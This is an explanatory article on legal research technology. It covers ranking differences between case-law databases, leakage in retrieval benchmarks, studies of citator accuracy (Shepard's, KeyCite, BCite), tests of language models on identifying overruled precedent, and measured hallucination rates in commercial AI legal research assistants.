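Because the ranking formulas are secret, the law librarian Susan Nevelow Mart compared their results. For *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (2017), Mart wrote 50 searches, ran each in Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext, and had law students judge the top ten results. Limiting every search to one jurisdiction made the comparison fair, because the databases then covered nearly the same cases. For example, Mart explains in the ABA Journal that every provider has the same reported Sixth Circuit cases, except for a few from 1925 to 1933.

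On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database's top ten results, and about 7% appeared in all six. The students judged 67% of Westlaw's results relevant, 57% of Lexis's, and around 40% of those from each of the other four databases.

These figures are nearly a decade old and don't describe today's products, though Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Mysterious Search Algorithms* (2023) retold Mart's experiment and still warned that rankings vary between databases. The figures also don't show how much citations contributed to the disagreement. Jenkins Law Library's *Database Search Algorithms* (2017), summarizing Mart's argument, notes that a search engine's designers decide how heavily to weigh a case's date, how often the search words appear, how close together they are and how authoritative the case is. Six teams made those choices separately, so a place in the top ten partly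 reflects one company's choices, and a lawyer who stops there may miss cases that a competitor would have put first.

### Tests that use citations from the future

Academic researchers can publish their methods and scores, but their tests have their own problem. They commonly test a case-law search system by giving it the facts or a passage from a real opinion, with the citation removed, and checking whether it finds the cases the judge cited. Some systems compare the query with both the text of each older case and the passages in later opinions that cite it. This helps a lot, because a later judge may sum up in one sentence a point that takes thirty pages in the original opinion.

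The trouble is that some of those sentences may be newer than the query. If a test uses an opinion from 2015, a system that reads descriptions from 2018 has help that no lawyer could have had in 2015. Liu, Liu and Tan (2026), in *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law*, measured how much this inflates the results. They used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which have exact dates, and counted the share of the correct cases that appeared in the first 1,000 results:

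| What the system could search | Correct cases found |
|---|---|
| The old cases' own text | 69.4% |
| Also descriptions in judgments dated before the query | 84.8% |
| Also descriptions in judgments of any date | 87.4% |

Descriptions of any date appeared to add 18.1 percentage points, but 2.7 of those points (14.9% of the gain) came from judgments dated on or after the day of the query. Liu and colleagues call this share the "phantom fraction". It would disappear in actual use, but most of the improvement was real.

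They found the same kind of inflation in a collection of 1.84 million US federal opinions, though it is harder to measure there because the collection records only the year of each decision. Lifting the date limit added 4.95 points. Opinions from clearly later years accounted for 3.55 of those points, but some of the gain came from opinions in the same year as the query, which may have been legitimately available. With the limit in place, later descriptions still raised the share of correct cases found from 54% to 70% on the main test.

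Favoring much-cited cases can also make a system look better than it is. When a test counts the cases the judge cited as the correct answers, much-cited cases are good guesses whatever the facts. On the main European test, ranking cases by citation count alone found 39% of the correct ones in the first 1,000 results. Word matching found 62%, and adding citation counts raised that to 71%. The system with the date limit reached nearly 80%, so it was doing more than picking popular cases. In the American collection, citation counts alone found only about 9%.

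Locke and Zuccon argue, more fundamentally, that citations are a poor answer key for tests of this kind, because judges cite cases for many reasons and don't cite every relevant case. A system could find a better precedent than the one the judge used and still be marked wrong.

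## Checking whether a case is still good law

A case's citation count goes up by one whether a later judge relies on it or overrules it. Citators record the difference with labels such as "followed by", "distinguished by" or "overruled by". *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) traces the idea to the early nineteenth century, when the jurist Joseph Story thought of adding letters to a printed table of cases, with D for doubted and O for overruled. Today's citators do this on a far larger scale, then reduce everything recorded about a case to one colored symbol beside its name.

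### Finding and labeling the later opinions

A program can recognize a full citation, such as *Miranda v. Arizona*, 384 U.S. 436, by its format. Later references to the same case are harder to identify because judges shorten them to "in *Miranda*", "*Miranda*, supra" (Latin for "above"), or "id., at 508", where *id.* means the source just cited. Many cases also have similar names. Gao's *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* describes how the Free Law Project uses Eyecite, its free program, to find all these forms in an opinion.

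Labeling is harder, because someone has to work out what the later judge did to the older case. According to LexisNexis' marketing page *Shepard's® Citations Service*, experienced attorney-editors read every case and follow strict guidelines. They choose from a fixed list of labels with written definitions. "Criticized by" means the later opinion disagrees with the case's reasoning or result, even if the later court has no power to overrule it. "Questioned by" means the later opinion doubts whether the case is still valid because of something that has happened since, such as a new statute or a Supreme Court ruling. Westlaw's KeyCite uses labels that stay closer to the wording of the opinions, and Westlaw published no definitions for them when Kirschenfeld compared the two services.

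A cruder method, which needs no editors, is to search opinions for standard phrases about what later happened to a case, such as "overruled on other grounds". The *Bluebook*, a manual of legal citation, lists these phrases. Bad Law Bot, a citator from the research company Fastcase, originally used only this method. It could find an overruling only after a later judge had mentioned it in a citation, but its results mostly matched KeyCite's. Fastcase staff looked up 3,800 of the cases it had marked as negative, and in KeyCite 3,465 of them had a red flag, 227 had a yellow flag and 108 had none.

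### One color for many labels

The labels are in a report that the lawyer has to open. The symbol is next to the case name, where everyone sees it. Vanderbilt University explains the main Shepard's symbols in a library guide, and Thomson Reuters' *What is a citator?* explains KeyCite's:

| Citator | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Shepard's | Red stop sign | A later court may have overruled or reversed the case |
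| Shepard's | Orange box with a Q | The case's validity may be in question |
| Shepard's | Yellow triangle | Other negative treatment, such as distinguishing, limiting or criticizing |
| KeyCite | Red flag | The case is no longer good for at least one point of law |
| KeyCite | Yellow flag | Negative treatment, but no reversal |

Kirschenfeld examined 116 of the cases from the Fastcase check that had a yellow flag on Westlaw. The flag covered 18 different labels, from "distinguished by", which may be harmless, to the potentially more serious "called into doubt by". When he looked up the same cases in Shepard's on Lexis, nearly half (52) had a red symbol, which is a stronger warning than yellow. Another 20 had an orange symbol, 37 had a yellow one, and 7 showed no negative treatment.

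Typical cases would show less disagreement, because all 116 of these were cases that Bad Law Bot had marked as negative and KeyCite had not given a red flag. Some of the red symbols also came from appeals in the same lawsuit, which Shepard's had recorded and KeyCite had not.

### What the color leaves out

A court can overrule one part of a decision and leave the rest standing. In *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld a regulation under the Clean Air Act. In doing so, it told courts to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as *Chevron* deference. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled that rule but said that *Chevron*'s holding on the Clean Air Act remains a precedent, as do earlier decisions that used the rule to uphold particular agency actions. A red symbol on *Chevron* is therefore right for a lawyer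 who cites the case for deference but misleading for one who cites it for what the Clean Air Act allows.

A law library handout from the University of San Diego tells students with a red-flagged case to find out which point of law is no longer good, and to drop the case only if that is the point they need. Lawyers may also avoid a good case because it has a caution symbol. *Legal AI in 2027* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes a hypothetical ruling about whether defendants get their appeals heard in time. In another case, the prosecution files late, so the judges distinguish the ruling, which then gets a caution symbol. A defendant may still be able to rely on the original holding.

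The symbol can also be too mild. KeyCite and Shepard's both showed yellow for *Mulhall v. Advance Security*, a 1994 Eleventh Circuit decision, even though the Eleventh Circuit had overruled it on another ground in 2003. The most negative treatment either service listed was a trial court's refusal to follow it. Bad Law Bot, which uses a list of stock phrases, had found the overruling through a citation in a later opinion.

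Citators have the most trouble when a court undermines a case without naming it. Kirschenfeld's example is *Brandenburger v. Thompson*, one of several lower-court cases that relied on a theory about who pays a winning plaintiff's lawyers. The Supreme Court rejected that theory in *Alyeska Pipeline*, and a trial judge in Ohio then listed *Brandenburger* among the cases that had used it. KeyCite labeled this "disagreed with by", although the Ohio judge was only reporting what the Supreme Court had done. Shepard's used "questioned by", which fits Shepard's definition of that label.

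The Ohio judge had made the connection, but when nobody has, a citator that works from citations has nothing to label. The circuits disagreed about whether *Ziglar v. Abbasi* had superseded their older precedents, and until each circuit decided, an editor could only have guessed.

### How often the commercial citators are wrong

The most thorough comparison is *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy* (2018), by Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School. Hellyer collected 357 pairs of cases in which the later case cites the earlier one and at least one of the three citators had labeled its treatment of the earlier case negative. All three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357 pairs, or 15%, according to Kristina Niedringhaus's review of the article in the online journal Jotwell.

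When citators disagree, the one reporting a negative relationship may be wrong, so Hellyer read the opinions and decided which labels were acceptable. A citator failed if it left out a negative relationship, called it positive or neutral, or described it as the wrong kind of negative. *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (Ambrogi, 2026) gives the failure rates as 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite.

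Hellyer acknowledges that the omissions involved unpublished opinions, which matter less to most lawyers. Wrong labels were the bigger problem. The US Supreme Court had overruled four of the older cases, which is the most serious negative treatment a case can receive. Each citator gave at least one of these a milder label, and one citator mislabeled three of the four. Four cases are far too few to rank the products, but people buy citators to avoid these errors.

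Hellyer also found that a wrong label on one relationship can lead to wrong labels on others. For example, a citator might record that a decision "distinguished" an older case when it actually overruled it. If a later opinion mentions in passing that the older case is no longer good law, an editor who trusts the existing entry may label that remark as mild criticism. The report then contains two wrong entries that support each other.

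Shepard's missed or mislabeled a third of the relationships in Hellyer's sample, but that doesn't mean a third of its symbols are wrong. The sample contains only relationships that at least one citator had called negative, and most citations aren't negative. Many of the relationships are also fairly mild. In a later study that reused 239 of them, "distinguished by" was an acceptable label for 132, and only 30 had a label meaning that the older case no longer stood. Confusing "distinguished" with "criticized" counts as a failure, but it may not change what a careful lawyer does next. A case's symbol also depends on all its citing relationships together, so one wrong label doesn't necessarily produce the wrong color.

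The sample has a bias in the other direction too. If all three citators missed a negative treatment, it could not get into the sample, so the true rate of omissions may be higher than Hellyer's figures suggest. The vendors have also had eight years to improve their products since. (Hellyer showed them the results before publication, and the article answers some of their criticisms.)

An older test suggests that Shepard's and KeyCite do much better when a court disapproves of a case explicitly. For NJLLA's *Three citators*, a New Jersey librarian searched for the phrase "we disapprove" and found 30 state cases that a later court had at least partly disapproved. Shepard's flagged the disapproval in 29 of them. KeyCite flagged all 30, though two of the flags were yellow and labeled "distinguished". BCite, a new addition to the comparison, gave only 6 cases a red symbol and labeled the disapproving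 opinion as positive in 18. When the librarian checked again in August 2011, BCite had changed 5 of those 18 to negative.

One of the 30 shows that a citator can flag an overruled case even after mislabeling the decision that overruled it. KeyCite had recorded the decision overruling *D.Y.F.S. v. R.G.* as an ordinary citation. It still gave *D.Y.F.S.* a red flag because a later opinion had recognized the overruling, and KeyCite had labeled that opinion correctly.

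Kirschenfeld studied the labels themselves. In 17 of his cases, Shepard's and KeyCite pointed to the same later opinion but described it differently. He read those opinions and judged Shepard's accurate in 11, KeyCite in 9, and neither in 2. He had to write KeyCite's definitions himself, which may have been unfair to it, and he concedes that 17 cases can't settle which citator is better.

Most recent comparisons come from vendors with a commercial interest in the results. LexisNexis' *Study Confirms Shepard's Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite* (2025) reports that Shepard's won for the fifth year in a row. The study measured how much analysis each service provides, not how much of it is correct.

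John Rizner, who led the development of a rival citator at the legal software company Filevine, ran a smaller test for Ambrogi's article. He counted the published opinions that each service listed as treating one case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*, negatively. Westlaw listed 28 and Lexis 13, with an overlap of about 41%. Those figures fit 12 shared opinions out of 29 in total, in which case Westlaw listed all but one of Lexis's opinions and 16 others. Rizner concluded that a firm with only one of the two services might be missing opinions. For this case, that would mostly be a problem for the firm with Lexis, unless Westlaw's extra labels were wrong, which can't be determined from the counts alone.

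### Asking a language model what an opinion overruled

Language models read quickly and cheaply, which makes them natural candidates to replace the editors. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested them on what should be the easy part of the job. They used 236 Supreme Court overrulings in which a majority of the justices had explicitly stated that the older case was overruled. For each one, they gave the model the full text of the newer decision, including any concurrences and dissents. Half of these texts were longer than 17,600 words.

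They set three tasks, which *Hohn v. United States* (1998) can illustrate. It overruled *House v. Mayo* (1945).

- **Naming:** Which case or cases did *Hohn* overrule? The answer counted as correct only if the model named all of them.
- **Confirming:** Did *Hohn* overrule *House*? The model could answer true, false or unknown, and the correct answer was always "true".
- **Reversing:** Did *House* overrule *Hohn*? The correct answer was always "false", because a decision from 1945 can't overrule one from 1998.

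These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | Naming | Confirming | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |

Some of the naming errors were near misses. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two cases, and an answer that named only one counted as wrong. In other answers, the model named a case that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule. In the strangest error, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered a question about a 1914 decision with a case from 1925.

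GPT-5 confirmed the most overrulings. When it failed, it answered "false" 55 times and "unknown" only 3 times, even though it had been given the text of the overruling decision each time. Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed far fewer, but its failures were 131 answers of "unknown" and only 5 of "false". GPT-5's failures are more worrying because a lawyer who gets a confident "false" may well cite the overruled case, whereas "unknown" will prompt them to read the opinion.

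The reversing task adds little because a model that answered "false" to everything would also score 100%, though Zhang and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that the models understand chronology. None of the tasks includes a newer decision that left the older one standing, so the study can't show how often the models would wrongly flag a decision as no longer good law.

Some of the scores also look odd. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the overruled case 73% of the time but confirmed the same fact only 42% of the time, so the form of the question clearly made a large difference. Qwen3 was a strong model at the time, so its scores of 1% or 2% may reflect the set-up more than its ability to find the word "overruled". Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to shallow reasoning.

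All the models did worse at naming when the overruling decision was old. GPT-5 was right for 82% of the decisions from 1954 on, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of the earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell less, from 75% to 72% to 65%. The earliest group has only 17 cases, of which GPT-5 got 6 right, but its drop in the middle group, with 65 cases, is harder to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic legal language and training text that is mostly modern. The models may also have memorized some famous modern overrulings, which would raise the recent scores even if they read those decisions no better.

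The models were current in mid-2025. Much stronger ones have replaced them, so these percentages are probably too low for a citator built today.

### The same task with Hellyer's cases

Explicit overrulings are rare, and editors spend much of their work distinguishing between milder labels. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested models on this task using Hellyer's data. The study excluded relationships on which reasonable experts might disagree, and found the later opinion on CourtListener for 239 of the remaining 329. Where Hellyer had accepted more than one label, any of them counted as correct.

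The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Each model chose once from a long list of specific labels and once from five broad ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad labels, with 79.1% correct. Its results varied by label:

| Broad label | Severity | Relationships with this label | Correctly found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidated | 5 | 30 | 21 |
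| Criticized or questioned | 4 | 49 | 27 |
| Limited or distinguished | 3 | 156 | 124 |
| Conflict noted | 2 | 16 | 12 |
| Neutral citation | 1 | 10 | 5 |

(The relationships add up to more than 239 because some have two acceptable labels.)

The model scored 79% overall, but a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%. The model also missed 9 of the 30 relationships in which the older case was no longer good law, which are the ones that matter most to a lawyer.

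GPT-5-mini scored highest on the specific labels, at 67.7%, compared with about 55% for always answering "distinguished by". It found only 4 of the 36 relationships that Hellyer's data marks as "criticized by" and none of the 9 marked "questioned by".

Demir and Canbaz argue that plain accuracy treats all mistakes alike, so they also measured how far off each answer was on the severity scale in the table. Mistaking an invalidated case for a neutral citation counts as four steps, while mistaking a criticized case for a distinguished one counts as one. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 0.39 steps on average. The measure is sensible, but it gives every step the same weight. Mistaking an invalidated case for a criticized one also counts as one step, even though a lawyer who relied on the invalidated case could lose as a result.

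Some of the errors are arguable. In one case, a bankruptcy court had complained of the "unintended and inequitable results" of the rule in *In re Matthews* and refused to follow it. The model labeled this "criticized or questioned", while Hellyer labeled it "not followed", and a lawyer would accept either. In another case, the model misread the opinion. The court had corrected one party's overbroad reading of *Kail v. Heckler*, but the model classified this as narrowing *Kail* itself.

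The model's 21% error rate is lower than the 33% Hellyer found for Shepard's, but this doesn't show that the model is more accurate than the editors. The model was given the later opinion and the name of the older case, while a citator has to find the relationship first. Demir and Canbaz also removed the ambiguous relationships and used five broad labels, under which some mistakes that Hellyer counted would not be errors. They write in one place that the models saw only the paragraphs discussing the older case, and in another that the models saw the whole opinion, which would be a harder test.

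### Law that changes after training

In both studies, the models could read the later opinion, but a model that answers from memory may never have seen it. Federal judges applied *Chevron* deference for forty years, and lawyers, professors and agencies wrote about it extensively. A model whose training text ended in the spring of 2024 would have learned a lot about *Chevron* but nothing about *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court decision that overruled it that June. Asked how courts review an agency's reading of a statute, the model would probably explain *Chevron* deference as current law and cite real cases that applied it, so a check for invented cases would not catch the error.

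More recent training text helps, but a model trained in 2026 has still learned from decades of opinions that apply the doctrine and only about two years of opinions that don't. It has to connect the older opinions to the newer decision and give the newer decision priority, which is roughly what a citator does.

Nor does a search engine fix this by itself. The text of an overruled opinion is the same as on the day the court issued it, so a model that finds and reads it will see nothing amiss. In Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, the Free Law Project describes a test of AI-written briefs by the legal AI company Harvey. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. In part of that test the models could search CourtListener, which has millions of citations but, so far, no finished citator. (LexisNexis, for its part,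 connects its AI research assistant to data from Shepard's.)

### The Free Law Project's open citator

The Free Law Project has been working on a citator since at least early 2025 and intends to make it free and open-source. Its first experiment, similar to that of Zhang and colleagues, tested whether a model could identify when one Supreme Court opinion overrules another. The developers combined 149 overruled opinions from a congressional list with randomly chosen opinions that had not been overruled, for about 1,000 in total.

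Eyecite found each place where the newer opinion mentions the older one, and the program sent the model that passage with the six sentences before and after it, rather than the whole opinion. The program also indicated whether the passage came from the lead opinion, a concurrence or a dissent, which matters because a dissenting justice may say that the majority has overruled a case when the majority denies it. The instructions included a definition of "overruling" and every form in which the older case's name might appear. The model had to reason step by step and rate its own confidence.

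Gao reports each model's recall, the share of overruled cases it identified, and its precision, the share of its "overruled" answers that were right. Of the many models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both recall above 90% and an F1 score, which combines recall and precision, above 80%. Only Mistral Large had precision above 80%, so at least a fifth of the cases that Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled overruled had not been.

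That would get worse in a real database. About 15% of the test cases were overruled, a much higher share than is likely among ordinary opinions. If the true share were 1% and the model made mistakes at the same rates as in the test, about four out of five of its warnings would be false, even on the most favorable reading of Gao's figures. The remedy is a better model or a person who checks each warning, and the models in this test are now well over a year old.

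To test a newer model, the developers need reliable answers to compare its output with. Gao's *Citator Expert Annotation Project*, an update from the Free Law Project, describes how about 30 law librarians, practicing lawyers and court clerks are producing those answers. At least two of them read each case and label how it treats the cases it cites, and a third decides if they disagree. By the time of the update, they had worked through more than 180 Supreme Court cases with over 7,600 citations, and had final labels for nearly 4,000 of those citations. They had also started on cases from lower federal courts and state courts, but had far fewer labels for them.

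The scheme has two labels that the commercial symbols lack. "Ambiguous" is for citations on which the experts could not agree. "Unverifiable" is for those the model can't judge confidently or where it has no solid evidence for its answer. GPT-5 could have used "Unverifiable" 55 times. Both labels seem like good ideas given Hellyer's study.

Free Law Project promised in *Our 2025 Director's Letter* (2025) to complete and launch the citator in 2026. As of November 17, 2026, Hicks still described it as under construction and recommended using a commercial citator until it was ready.

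### Citators that check a passage

Filevine launched its citator on September 1, alongside a tool that checks the citations in a finished document (Filevine, 2026). The citator differs from Shepard's and KeyCite mainly in that the user starts with a passage. Lawyers highlight the sentences in an opinion that state the rule they want to cite, and the software looks for later decisions that undercut that rule.

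According to Ambrogi, the software follows the network of citations, as any citator does, and also looks for opinions with similar reasoning, whether or not they cite the case. Language models then read the most likely candidates and write a report on the conflicts, with a severity rating for each decision. The similarity search could, for example, find a 1985 decision and a 2005 decision that contradict each other but never cite each other. Shepard's and KeyCite work from citations, so they would miss such a conflict until a later judge pointed it out.

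This is a promising way to find cases that courts undermine without naming them, but two decisions can conflict without the later one overruling the earlier. If the 1985 decision comes from the Fifth Circuit and the 2005 decision from the Ninth, both may be good law in their own circuits. If both come from panels of the same circuit, the older one usually controls. The user still has to apply the rules about which courts bind which.

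Checking one passage also creates a problem that the older citators don't have. Rizner confirmed to Ambrogi that a lawyer who checks one holding in a long opinion might never learn that a higher court had reversed the case on another. Filevine's chief executive, Ryan Anderson, suggested highlighting the whole opinion, but conceded that the company had not tested this. The collection also has no statutes or regulations yet, so if a legislature changes the rule in a case, the software can detect the change only through a later opinion that mentions it.

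Anderson says the citator performs as well as or better than Shepard's and KeyCite. The evaluation Filevine shared with Ambrogi covers the document checker, so it is not evidence for that claim. A fair test would run all three products on a set of holdings whose status experts had already settled, much like the set the Free Law Project is building.

LexisNexis is moving in the same direction. It already attaches Shepard's symbols to headnotes, the editors' summaries of individual points at the top of an opinion. In November 2026 it described its Point of Law Graph, which is meant to show which holding a later court followed, limited or distinguished, and on what facts. Software builds the connections and legal experts review them. LexisNexis reports that in an internal test, its own experts scored answers about 10 percentage points more useful when the graph was added to ordinary case retrieval.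 That result doesn't show how accurately the graph identifies bad law.

Legora, a Swedish legal AI company and one of the new competitors, is also hiring a team of attorney-editors to help its software cite case law accurately, according to Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'*.

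## Research assistants that search first and then write

A lawyer using search rankings, court filters and citators still has to read the results and work out an answer. AI research assistants search for cases and then write the answer. Information about which court decided a case, and whether the case still stands, can get lost at any point between the question and the answer.

### From question to answer

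Suppose such a tool had existed in July 2014, just after *Riley*, and a lawyer in Texas had typed, "Can police search an arrested person's phone without a warrant?"

The tool first has to turn the question into a search. The question mentions neither Texas nor a date, so the tool must take the jurisdiction from a setting, ask for it or guess. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) finds that the language of a question influences the guess, and that the guess can be wrong even when the answer reads well. The tool also has to identify the legal issue. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial research assistants. One question asked whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit after a plane crash. The real issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, retrieved material about motions to dismiss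 in bankruptcy and patent cases.

Next, the tool ranks passages by how similar they are to the question. A program called an embedding model has already turned every passage in the database into a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the question. If the question's numbers are q₁ to qₙ and a passage's are p₁ to pₙ, a common measure of similarity is

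similarity = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (|q| × |p|)

where |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of q₁ to qₙ, and |p| is the same for the passage. The result is 1 when the two lists are proportional and lower when they differ.

This formula includes neither the rank of the court nor whether the decision is still good law. *Finley*, *Riley* and the Ohio decision all discuss searching an arrested person's phone without a warrant, so all three would score high, and *Finley* could easily come first. Many systems combine this formula with ordinary word matching, which also leaves out both factors.

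Similarity can also mislead in simpler ways. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure order by a different judge, probably because the order uses the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words and the plaintiff was named William Luther.

Cutting documents into passages can remove context, such as whether a passage comes from the holding, a dissent or a summary of one side's argument. De Martim gives an example from Brazil's constitution. One item in a list names religious organizations, but it has no legal effect when read alone, because the prohibition is in the clause that introduces the list.

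The tool can use court and citator data in the third step. It could drop cases from outside the Fifth Circuit and the Supreme Court, or attach a warning to *Finley*. In LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Jeffrey Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, said that Lexis+ AI validates citations with Shepard's and uses other services to rank content. According to Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's tool searches KeyCite markers along with cases, statutes and headnotes. It is unclear from either description whether a binding decision ranks above a persuasive one.

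Even a perfect citator wouldn't catch every error these tools make. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion restrictions with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool took the standard from a description in another case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, and linked to that case. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and the citator check, which covered *Reynolds* rather than *Casey*, showed a positive Shepard's symbol.

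A filter may even make an error harder to find. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. In an answer about when courts of equity may decide other legal issues, it included an exception whose wording appeared only in a Missouri appeals court decision, which was listed among the search results below the answer. The Missouri Supreme Court had overruled that decision on this point. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool writes its statements first, then adds citations and leaves out any case with a red flag. If this guess from outside the company is right, the filter removes the citation that would have warned the reader but leaves the overruled rule in the answer.

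Finally, the model writes the answer from the question and the selected passages. It has to determine on its own which passages control, and it may also draw on its training. Magesh and colleagues point out that a model trained on thousands of statements of a general rule may follow that rule even when a retrieved passage contains the exception that applies.

A research tool can find the right case but fail to treat it as binding when it writes the answer. Lexis+ AI was asked what employees must prove about the cause when they claim their employer punished them for taking family or medical leave. It answered that the Eleventh Circuit had not definitively ruled, and that some courts used one standard and some another. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.* for the first standard and two other decisions for the second. All three citations were real, but *Lapham* was the Eleventh Circuit's own most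 recent decision and settled the question, while the other two were older rulings by lower courts.

If the search misses the controlling case, the answer may still contain no false statements. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, notes that an omission leaves no trace in the text, so the only way to discover it is to redo the research. Williams cites a New York judge who named "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem in AI-generated filings, for example when they ignore controlling decisions of the state's Appellate Division.

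### Testing three commercial tools

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, wanted to know how often such errors happen. They registered their questions publicly on March 22, 2024, before running the test, so that they could not later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. (They had tried one of the questions beforehand, and they reworded a few during the test, which made little difference to the results.) There were 202 questions:

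- 80 on general legal research, including questions from bar exam practice books
- 70 that depended on a place or date, such as whether the Sixth Circuit requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached a solar panel
- 30 about simple facts, such as who wrote a particular opinion

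They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 in March and April 2024, and to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool search their companies' case-law databases. Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and articles by Thomson Reuters' lawyers. GPT-4 answered without searching any documents.

The team graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement, or if it cited a source that did not support the point or did not apply. An answer that cited an overruled case or a case from the wrong jurisdiction therefore counted as hallucinated, even if the case existed and the answer stated the law correctly. An answer counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave correct information without a source. The rest counted as accurate. A fourth person, who had not seen the original grades,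 regraded a sample of 48 answers and gave the same grade to 85% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 |

(The lengths leave out refusals.)

Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, mainly because it seldom gave a complete answer. Among complete answers, the rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Practical Law. Westlaw's longer answers also gave it more chances to be wrong, since a single false statement was enough to fail the whole answer.

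GPT-4, which did not search before answering, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, a higher rate than the tools that did search. The 43% figure comes from LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, which took it from a chart in the paper. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4 because the researchers had instructed it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

### What went wrong

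The three commercial tools list the documents they retrieved. By comparing those lists with the answers, Magesh and colleagues could make an informed guess at what had caused each hallucination. Many had more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
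| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are shares of each tool's hallucinations, and Westlaw had about twice as many hallucinations as the others. Multiplying each share by the tool's hallucination rate gives a percentage of all questions, which is a better comparison. Inapplicable authority (a source from the wrong court or jurisdiction, about the wrong statute, or no longer good law) contributed to a hallucination on 6% to 8% of questions for every tool. Faulty reasoning contributed on about 5% of questions for Lexis+ AI and 20% for Westlaw, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between their hallucination rates.

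De Martim argues that once a tool retrieves real documents, the problem moves from the writing to the search. That fits Lexis+ AI fairly well, but not Westlaw, whose search often found relevant cases that the model then misread.

In the clearest court-hierarchy error, Westlaw's tool generated an answer stating that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a 2013 US Supreme Court decision on a question of federal law. No state court can do that, and the Nebraska opinion doesn't cite *Millbrook*. Software could reject this answer automatically using only a simple table of which courts rank above which.

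The same table would not help with another of Westlaw's errors, because that error involved two decisions of the same court. A Ninth Circuit panel had held that using the interest on clients' pooled trust accounts for charity was automatically a taking of their property. The full court then overruled the panel, but the tool presented the panel's holding as the Ninth Circuit's.

In other answers, the model presented one side's argument as the court's ruling. The defendant in *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* argued that a federal sentencing statute was unconstitutional, and the Tenth Circuit rejected the argument. Westlaw's tool cited the case as recognizing that the statute was unconstitutional. It made a similar mistake with *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute about virtual property in the online game Second Life. The opinion mentions that Linden, the game's owner, announced it would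 recognize players' full intellectual property rights, but the tool attributed that recognition to the court.

Appeals create the same problem, because an appeals court usually describes the lower court's ruling before reversing it. In *Doo v. Packwood*, a California trial court had found that a ban on running a grocery store in a certain building was unenforceable. The appeals court reversed, but Westlaw's tool reported the trial court's finding as the result. Similarly, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as in force, citing the decision in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck it down. The words the tools relied on do appear in these opinions, so a lawyer who searched for them would find them and might be reassured.

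The tools rarely agreed with false premises. The percentages in the table work out to about three such answers across all three tools. LLRX nevertheless ranks such agreement second among its patterns of AI error and warns that tools often invent support for a mistaken user. The study's counts don't support that warning for these products, but the study asked only 22 false-premise questions, and its graders accepted a refusal to answer them as correct if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources.

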